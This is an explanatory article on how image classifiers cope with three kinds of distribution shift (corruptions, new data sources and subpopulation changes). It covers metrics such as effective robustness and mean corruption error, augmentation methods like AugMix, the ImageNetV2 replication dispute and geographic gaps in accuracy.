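# Three kinds of distribution shift in computer vision, and whether robustness to one carries over to the others

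## What are the three kinds of shift, and what does it mean for robustness to carry over?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label, such as "dog", "school bus" or "tumour", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting the network's internal numbers to minimise its average error on a set of labelled images. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The best-known training set is ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

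To test a classifier, developers usually split a collection of images at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. Statisticians treat both parts as draws from a single probability distribution P(x, y) over pairs of an image x and a label y. The classifier's standard accuracy is the share of held-out images it labels correctly. If that share is 90%, the classifier should label about nine in ten new images correctly, provided they come from the same distribution.

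The data a model is tested or used on often differs from its training data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife survey moves its cameras to another valley. Any such difference is a distribution shift, and a model is robust to a shift if its accuracy holds up under it. No model can be robust to every shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No model could detect that change from the images alone. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless the reader knows which shift it concerns, and the literature is imprecise about this. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) call robustness "an overloaded term", which different researchers apply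 to plain test accuracy, altered images, new domains and deliberate attacks.

### Corruptions, data sources and subpopulations

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, sorted the shifts that researchers usually study into data corruptions, differences in data sources, and subpopulation shifts.

A corruption changes an existing image without changing its correct label. A researcher takes a held-out photograph of a dog, adds grainy noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression, and checks whether the classifier still labels it "dog". Every corrupted image has a clean original, so the researcher knows what caused any loss of accuracy and can make the corruption stronger or weaker.

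A data-source shift arises when the test images come from an independent collection made for the same task. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on ImageNet and tested on PASCAL VOC, a separate set of labelled photographs. The cameras, places, choice of pictures and annotators' habits may all differ at once, and nobody has a full list of the differences. Santurkar and colleagues warn that even a deliberate attempt to match an old dataset can leave a statistical bias in the new one.

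A subpopulation shift changes how well each subpopulation within a class is represented. For example, if the only dogs in the training set are poodles and terriers, a classifier may fail to recognize Dalmatians as dogs. In milder cases, every breed is present in training but some are rare. Researchers studying this shift often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subpopulation where the model does worst, because average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a small group is low. Santurkar and colleagues built tests for this shift by merging ImageNet classes into broader ones and leaving some of the original classes out of training.

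### Where the borders blur

A researcher can create the three kinds of shift by altering the images in a test set, collecting new ones, or changing the mix of images. Outside the laboratory, a single event can cause more than one kind of shift.

Photographs from another country can be a subpopulation shift or a new data source, depending on the training set. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, including one for recognising land use in satellite images. In one of their examples, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. They treat this regional gap as a subpopulation shift because the training set contains images from both continents. If the model had been trained only on images from the Americas, the African images would be a new data source. The dataset also contains a shift to new domains, because the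 test images come from later years than the training images.

Koh and colleagues' notation makes it plain why the border is soft. They write the data as a mixture of domains d, such as regions, hospitals or cameras, each with its own distribution P_d:

P_train = Σ_d q_d^train · P_d and P_test = Σ_d q_d^test · P_d

The weights q_d give each domain's share. If the test domains all have a training weight of zero, the problem is generalising to new domains. If they have positive training weights that differ from their test weights, it is a subpopulation shift. But a training weight of one in a hundred thousand is zero for most practical purposes, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some problems fall between the two. The absent Dalmatians would be a new domain under their rule, but Santurkar and colleagues count them as a subpopulation. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025)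 uses "subpopulation shift" more narrowly, for cases with a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Its example is a collection of celebrity portraits with very few blond men, on which models tend to use gender to predict hair colour.

Weather is also hard to classify. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if someone made it by modifying existing images and natural if the images are unmodified. By this rule real fog is a natural shift, although simulated fog is on their list of corruptions. Santurkar and colleagues give unexpected weather as an example of an unseen subpopulation. Drenkow and colleagues prefer to treat it as a rare draw from the original distribution, like snow in Florida, and reserve the word "shift"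 for true changes, such as a move to a country with different street signs. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) classifies weather and lighting as distribution shifts but puts noise and blur under a separate heading.

Synthetic weather is sometimes a poor substitute for real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models trained on clear street scenes and tested them on both synthetic corruptions and photographs of real night, rain, snow and fog. Across models, performance under synthetic snow correlated closely with performance under real snow (0.867). For fog the correlation was only 0.349, lower than the correlation between synthetic frost and real fog (0.680). The models labeled every pixel of a driving scene, so these figures may not hold for classifiers that label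 whole images.

Still, some evidence suggests that models respond differently to the different kinds of shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared unseen subtypes with corruptions at strengths chosen to reduce accuracy by the same amount. On every dataset, the model's confidence fell less on the unseen subtypes, even though it was wrong equally often. The comparison is weaker on one dataset, where only three of the fifteen corruptions could be matched this way. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) goes further and treats each corruption and each dataset as its own family, on the grounds that remedies differ even within one type. For most purposes it is enough to name a shift after how researchers built the test set, though two tests of the same kind may still have little in common.

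### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of P(x, y) changes. The distribution factors as P(x)·P(y|x), the frequency of each image times the chance of each label given that image, or as P(y)·P(x|y).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the hardest to handle, because the link the model learned between image and label no longer holds.

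Corruptions come closest to covariate shift, since the images change and their labels do not. A different mix of dog breeds is also covariate shift, because a Dalmatian is a dog in either collection. Spurious correlations are slightly harder to classify. Suppose that most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them and most in the test photographs do not. The right label for a whole image stays the same, but the probability of "waterbird" given the background alone changes, so a model that relies on the background faces something very like concept shift in that feature. A data-source shift can combine all of these: new cameras change P(x), classes that were equally common in the training set may have very different frequencies in the real world, and new annotators may draw the line between two classes differently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying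 view on dataset shift in classification*, considered shifts in which both factors change at once and judged them, at the time, impossible to solve.

Unlike most vision papers, Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the terms to the direction of cause and effect. By their definitions, covariate shift occurs only where x determines y, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") only where y produces x, as a disease produces symptoms. Blur is therefore concept shift if we assume that the dog produces the picture, since blur changes P(x|y) but not P(y), and covariate shift if we assume that an annotator reads the label off the picture.

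*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift is ill-defined when test images lie outside the range of the training images, as heavily corrupted ones may. P(y|x) is undefined for such images under the training distribution, so it can't be compared with P(y|x) under the test distribution. The standard correction for covariate shift also fails for these images. It weights each training image by the ratio of its probability in the test data to its probability in the training data, and the weight would have to be infinite where the training probability is zero. The statistical terms are useful for describing what has changed, but they are little help in predicting whether a classifier that copes with blur will also cope with Dalmatians.

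### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Robustness is awkward to measure because models that do better on ordinary images also tend to do better on shifted ones. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still one point ahead under shift, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost only five.

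Their solution is to compare each model with what ordinary models achieve. They take models trained on ImageNet without any special measure for robustness, plot accuracy under shift against standard accuracy, and fit a line through the points. The line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy under shift that one would expect of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. With acc₁ for standard accuracy and acc₂ for accuracy under shift, the effective robustness of a model f is

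ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero, however accurate it is. The fit works best on a log-odds scale rather than on percentages. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) write it as β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the log-odds of a correct answer, expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b come from the fit.

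With the made-up values w = 1 and b = −ln 2, the shift halves every ordinary model's odds of being right. An ordinary model at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. An ordinary model at 90% would drop to 81.8%. Relative to these baselines, the example's 80% model has an effective robustness of +8.3 points and its 90% model has −5.8 points.

Effective robustness alone can flatter a bad idea, because an intervention may lift a model above the line while lowering both of its accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness. If f′ is the model f after some intervention, then

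τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

which is simply the gain or loss under shift. The two measures do come apart in practice. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it, gave variants of one standard network (ResNet-50) an average ρ of +4.3 points on a test of neighbouring video frames, and an average τ of −8.5. The opposite can happen as well. With the made-up baseline above, an intervention that moves an ordinary model from 80% to 90% standard accuracy, and along the line from 66.7% to 81.8% under shift, has a τ of about 15 points and a ρ of zero. Taori and colleagues ask that a useful intervention score above zero on both.

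The value of ρ depends on the baseline, which Taori and colleagues note may follow a different trend on other shifts or vary with the model's architecture. Shi and colleagues found a more serious weakness when the models have different training data. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using one shifted test set for both. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, and the ImageNet models did when held-out YFCC images were the standard test. Shi and colleagues correct for this by predicting accuracy under shift from the model's accuracies on both standard test sets, x and y, with β(x, y) = expit(w_x·logit(x) + w_y·logit(y) + b). A value of ρ for a model trained on unusual data is hard to interpret without knowing which standard test set was used to calculate it.

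### What "robustness transfers" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The claim that robustness carries over may be about rankings, meaning that models that do well under one shift also do well under another. Agnihotri and colleagues tested a claim of this sort and found a correlation of 0.759, across the models they compared, between average performance on synthetic corruptions and performance in bad real-world conditions. They did not control for performance on clear scenes, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some models are better overall.

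Saying that robustness carries over may mean that an intervention, such as a change to training, architecture or data, that helps under one shift also helps under another. Testing this requires comparing the same model with and without the change and measuring τ for each shift. A correlation between model rankings under the two shifts is not enough. Taori and colleagues found that some corruptions, including blur and brightness, predicted results on independently collected photographs better than others did, yet models trained on blur or brightness showed no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

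The claim that robustness carries over may also mean that a gain remains on the second shift after controlling for standard accuracy, so that ρ on that shift rises too. An intervention that makes a model better at everything can satisfy the claim about interventions and fail this one. Adversarial training on the video frames did the reverse, with a positive ρ and a negative τ.

Authors do not always distinguish findings about models from findings about interventions. Koh and colleagues write that robustness "need not transfer across shifts" and give an example of each in the same sentence. The first is that models can withstand corruptions but not a change of dataset, and the second is that a method improves robustness on a standard vision dataset but harms it on satellite images.

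Which claim matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing among finished models can use their rankings without knowing what produced them. A developer deciding whether to add blurred images to the training set needs to know what effect that intervention has. Controlling for standard accuracy matters most to researchers who want to know whether a method improves robustness beyond what a generally better model would achieve.

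## How is robustness to image corruptions measured, and what improves it?

Most research on corruptions uses a test set called ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's held-out validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
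- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every image. Most of the corruptions imitate something that goes wrong with real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors cause impulse noise, and a fast-moving camera produces motion blur. The effect varies from image to image where possible, so every foggy image has its own fog cloud.

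The test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions its developers did not anticipate, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions but allow training on other distortions. They also supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods before the final test.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides the object, while extra brightness usually doesn't. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E_{s,c} is the share of images that the model mislabels under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

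CE_c = (Σ_s E_{s,c}) / (Σ_s E_{s,c}^AlexNet)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

mCE = (1/15) · Σ_c CE_c

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two corruptions. Under noise, the model's error rates at the five severities are 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70%, which add up to 300. AlexNet's are 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90%, which add up to 400. The model's corruption error for noise is 300/400, or 75%. Under brightness, the model's error rates add up to 150 and AlexNet's to 250, so the model's corruption error is 60%. The mCE is the average of the two corruption errors, 67.5%.

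A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. The model in the example mislabels 45% of corrupted images, although its mCE is 67.5%.

To separate robustness from accuracy on clean images, Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term before dividing. If the clean error is 20% for the invented model and 40% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (300 − 100)/(400 − 200) for noise and (150 − 100)/(250 − 200) for brightness, which is 100% in both cases. The model makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but corruption raises the error rates of both by the same number of percentage points.

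Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, and an mCE of 76.7%. Its relative mCE was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better architectures had barely changed corruption robustness, apart from the gains in clean accuracy. Relative mCE serves the same purpose as effective robustness, but its baseline is a single old network, AlexNet.

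Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, while *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports 80.6% for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error. Training details may explain some of this difference. Another possible cause, which *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions, is that researchers have produced the corrupted images in slightly different ways. The published ImageNet-C images were corrupted and then lightly compressed as JPEGs, whereas images that a researcher corrupts in memory are not compressed afterwards. It is safer to compare a method with the baseline from the same paper than with the best score from another one.

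### Training on altered images

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues added uniform noise to randomly chosen patches of each image, avoiding Gaussian noise because it is one of the test corruptions. Tuning the method over 30 settings reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 74.3%. The largest gains were on the three noise corruptions, while performance on fog did not improve.

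Hendrycks and colleagues' own method, AugMix, uses a wider range of changes. It makes three copies of each training image and alters each copy with a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original, again in random proportions. The blending matters because a long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable.

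The program does this twice, so the network sees the original image and two different blends. Training then minimises

L(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p_1; p_2)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is a penalty for giving the three versions different class probabilities p_orig, p_1 and p_2, and λ sets its weight. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the three predictions,

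JS = (1/3) · (KL[p_orig‖M] + KL[p_1‖M] + KL[p_2‖M])

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero if all three predictions agree.

AugMix reduced the mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and slightly reduced the clean error. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur. They also tested the contribution of each part of the method on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test with small images in ten classes. Ordinary training had an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of operations reduced it to 17.0%, adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from variety in the training images.

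Stylised training uses a style-transfer program to repaint each photograph with the colours and textures of another picture while leaving the shapes roughly intact. The network trains on both the repainted and the original photographs, in the hope that it will rely less on texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that this reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 69.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar gain, but clean error rose by more than three points.

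The table gives some of the ResNet-50 results that Hendrycks and colleagues report. The last three columns give corruption errors for individual corruptions. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 79 | 80 | 75 |
| Noise patches | 24.5 | 74.3 | 67 | 77 | 75 |
| Stylised images | 27.2 | 73.3 | 69 | 82 | 69 |
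| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| AugMix and stylised images | 25.2 | 64.9 | 61 | 72 | 63 |

The averages don't show some losses on individual corruptions. Stylised training slightly worsened performance on zoom blur, and adding it to AugMix erased almost half of AugMix's gain on that corruption.

### Changing the network or its statistics

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which replace a signal z with γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the training data and γ and β are learned constants. Corrupting the images can change the distribution of the signals, so that the stored μ and σ no longer fit. The remedy is to recompute μ and σ by running a batch of corrupted test images through the network, which requires no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural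 Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) cites work by Schneider and colleagues which found that this can reduce errors on corrupted images.

Unlike AugMix, recomputing the statistics uses information about the corruption that the model faces, though only at test time. It also needs enough similar images to give a reliable estimate. A camera that has been in fog for an hour can supply them, but a service that receives single photographs from thousands of different phones may not be able to.

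Changing the architecture can help as much as changing the training data. When Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, a related design with parallel branches, the mCE fell from 76.7% to 68.2%, although the clean error fell by only one point. DenseNet-121, in which each layer passes its output to many later ones, had a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4%), so better accuracy on clean images can't explain its lower mCE.

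### Does robustness carry over from one corruption to another?

If robustness did not carry over from one corruption to another, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over to new data sources or rare subpopulations. The early evidence was discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network on each of several distortions, using 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "car", and tested every network on all the distortions. Each network beat human observers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, on the distortion it had trained on. On the other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of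 noise look much alike to people.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. These networks did well on all eight but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Humans were more robust than ordinary networks to nearly all the distortions in the study, including many they could not have seen before, so more general robustness is possible in principle.

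Taori and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ImageNet-C. They trained several ResNet-50s on a few corruptions each, choosing the corruption and severity at random for every image. Robustness sometimes transferred to other corruptions, but overall the networks were robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. They also noticed that adversarial training made models less robust to some corruptions, such as contrast changes.

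These results seem to conflict with those of AugMix, which uses none of the 15 corruptions in training yet reduced the error on every one. To explain this, Mintun and colleagues argue that an augmentation, meaning a change made to training images, helps against corruptions that resemble it, even if quite different formulas produce the two. For example, AugMix can overlay several shifted copies of an image, and the result looks like motion blur. In their first experiment, geometric augmentations like this one greatly reduced errors under motion blur, while changes of colour did not help.

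To test the idea more widely, they needed a measure of resemblance. They describe each transformation t by a vector f(t), the average change that it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

d = min_a ‖f(a) − E_c[f(c)]‖

where a runs over 100,000 random augmentations from the scheme and E_c[f(c)] is the average vector for the corruption. They use the closest augmentation, not the average one, because a few relevant examples seem to be enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

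Mintun and colleagues compared 512 training schemes, made from every combination of nine simple operations, on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but weak for brightness. Correlations remained strong when they used the augmented images only to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics, not for training.

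If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should be smaller on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like the original 15. They called the new test ImageNet-C-bar and set its severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on it (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The next table shows how many percentage points each method cut from the average error on each test. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches, AutoAugment applies operations that a search program selected for accuracy on clean images, and ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible.

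| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |

Every method helped less on the new corruptions, some much less than others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on the old test, ImageNet-C, but AugMix's gain was almost five times as large on the new one. Patch Gaussian also had an unfair advantage on ImageNet-C because that test contains Gaussian noise. The figures for ANT are less comparable because they come from a published model with different training settings. Even the strongest combination Mintun and colleagues tested, AugMix with DeepAugment, reduced the error by 17.1 points on the old test but only 9.4 on the new one.

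Mintun and colleagues found evidence that the new corruptions are not simply harder to learn to resist. They tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as their architecture or a very large training set. Three did better on the new test than on the old one, and the other two did worse by at most 1.1 points.

The explanation doesn't account for every result. Training on stylised images helped on ImageNet-C but lost most of its benefit on the new test, even though stylised images don't look like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylised training mainly protects against changes in fine texture, which are rarer in the new set. The distance measure also placed one new corruption, a scatter of dark pixels, far from impulse noise, although the two are similar in concept and all the methods helped against the new one. Human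 judgement would have been a better guide there, but it would have been wrong about the two kinds of noise in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues.

It makes sense for developers to use many different augmentations, because Mintun and colleagues found that adding irrelevant ones usually did little harm as long as a relevant one was present. They also recommend testing a method on corruptions unlike those used to develop it. ImageNet-C's four spare corruptions are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

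Robustness to strong corruptions doesn't guarantee stable predictions under mild ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often the predicted label changed. Two network designs that process an image at several scales had a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than ResNet-50, but their predictions weren't noticeably more stable. Adding batch normalisation to an older network, VGG-19, lowered its mCE but made its predictions less stable. AugMix improved both mCE and stability.

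### Newer tests and larger models

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes several later test sets that cover effects ImageNet-C leaves out. 3D Common Corruptions (ImageNet-3DCC) accounts for the geometry of the scene. ImageNet-C blurs a whole photograph uniformly, but a real lens focused on a nearby dog keeps the dog sharp and blurs the trees behind it. ImageNet-3DCC includes near and far focus, camera movement in different directions, fog that depends on depth, flash, low light and video compression. Continuously Changing Corruptions combines corruptions in pairs and varies their severity gradually over time.

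Wang and colleagues point out that each corruption affects particular spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and that ordinary augmentations cover only a limited range of them. Some newer methods therefore alter the frequencies directly. One of these, APR-SP, splits an image into amplitude (how strong each frequency is) and phase (where its peaks and troughs lie), then mixes the amplitudes of two images while leaving the phase unchanged. This trains the network to rely on phase, which is less sensitive to noise and other common corruptions.

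It is less clear whether larger models solve the problem. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2%, six points below ResNeXt-50, and a lower relative mCE. They expected still larger networks to improve further. Wang and colleagues later used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-P to test models ranging from early convolutional networks to recent foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied datasets. They found that robustness did not necessarily increase with the size of the model or its training set, and that the largest models brought negligible gains for the extra computation. The two findings are compatible, since the first is based on a few networks of moderate size, while the second includes much larger ones and takes into account the computation they require.

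## What happens when images come from a different place, time or group of users?

Unlike corrupted images, photographs from a new source have no clean originals to compare them with. Someone else took them, often for another purpose, and the objects in them sometimes look different.

### Tests across datasets

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) showed how much image datasets differ by training a simple classifier to guess which of 12 popular ones an image came from. Trained on 1,000 images from each, it was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. This is partly unsurprising, since some datasets contained mostly street scenes and others mostly single objects. But even with only cropped images of cars from five datasets, a classifier could name the source of 61% of them, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars,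 and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

They then trained classifiers to find images containing a car, each on a single dataset, and tested each classifier on all six datasets in the experiment. The score was average precision, which is high when images with a car rank above images without one. It averaged 53.4% on the dataset used for training and 27.5% on the others. Training on Caltech-101 led to the largest drop, from 96.9% to 26.7%, while training on PASCAL VOC led to a small one, from 35.2% to 32.6%. These classifiers predate modern neural networks, so the size of the drops is out of date.

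Such comparisons also mix the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other datasets, because two of those were easy. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. On ImageNet's test images, classifiers trained on other datasets averaged 13.1%, compared with 20.7% for the one trained on ImageNet.

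Torralba and Efros suggested four causes. Datasets favour certain kinds of scene (selection bias), and photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways (capture bias). Annotators may use different names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn" (label bias). A dataset's examples of "not a car" may leave out things that look like cars (negative set bias). ObjectNet, a later test set, targets capture bias by varying the angles and backgrounds in its photos of household objects.

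### ImageNetV2 and the dispute over its drop

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep all of these differences as small as possible. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation images. They took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr that were uploaded in a similar period, since cars and mobile phones had changed. Paid workers then looked at grids of 48 images and selected those belonging to a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

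Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well (in percent):

acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2

Recht and colleagues considered whether researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. If so, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with roughly 1.1 points on the new one. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy, so the remaining explanation was some difference between the images themselves.

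The drop in accuracy depended heavily on how the images were chosen. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same candidate images. When they used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they used the ten most frequently selected images in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set.

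They also offered a simple model of why the results fall on a line. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the classifier's accuracy is

α = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to a model's accuracies on two test sets gives two linear functions of s, so each transformed accuracy is also a linear function of the other. A harder test set lowers every score but does not change the models' ranking. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It still suggests why effective robustness is useful: a model well above the line must have coped with something other than general difficulty.

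Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the new images were harder because of a flaw in the matching. They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one in which every coin is fair. If we flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and appear to match the rigged ones, but about half of those will land tails on the next flip.

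Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are noisy in the same way. ImageNet's images had already passed a filter for quality, while the Flickr candidates had not. A Flickr image with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to owe it to luck. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues assume that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, written p_ImageNet, and a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr, written p_Flickr. With n workers per image, matching produces the mixture

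n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr

If α and β are both 2 and n is 10, the new test set behaves like a mix of 71% images from the intended distribution and 29% unfiltered Flickr images.

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if their explanation is correct.

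They then estimated how accurate models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. The drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. Two simpler methods gave drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the figure depends on the statistical method, but all three are less than half the original drop. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail on new photographs of equal difficulty. It is still useful for comparing models, because a test set that is too hard can still rank them correctly.

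### Countries and incomes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, with each household's country and income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used it to test five commercial image-recognition services and one research model on 117 classes of object, photographed in 264 homes in 54 countries. Annotators based in the United States judged an answer correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the object.

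Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with incomes below $50 a month than in homes with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Many of the objects looked different. For example, all six systems labelled a photograph of soap from Nepal as food. Some objects also appeared in unfamiliar places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

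The training data help explain this. DeVries and colleagues found that ImageNet and two other popular datasets had few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Dataset builders also tend to search the web in English, and a search for the Hindi word for "wedding" returns very different pictures than the English word does.

The meaning of a label can also change. Dollar Street sometimes labels objects by use, so "refrigerators" in poorer homes may be pots for keeping things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A model that correctly answered "straw mat" would be marked wrong. The Atlas project therefore gave each image two new descriptions, one of the object's function ("object used for sleeping") and one of the object itself.

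Income, image quality and photographic style may vary together in Dollar Street. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) controlled more of these factors in *GeoDE*. They paid more than 4,500 people to photograph objects from 40 classes, and collected 61,940 images in roughly equal numbers from six regions. They asked for good light, no blur, and an unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the picture. Label frequencies and the most obvious corruptions should therefore explain little of any gap between regions.

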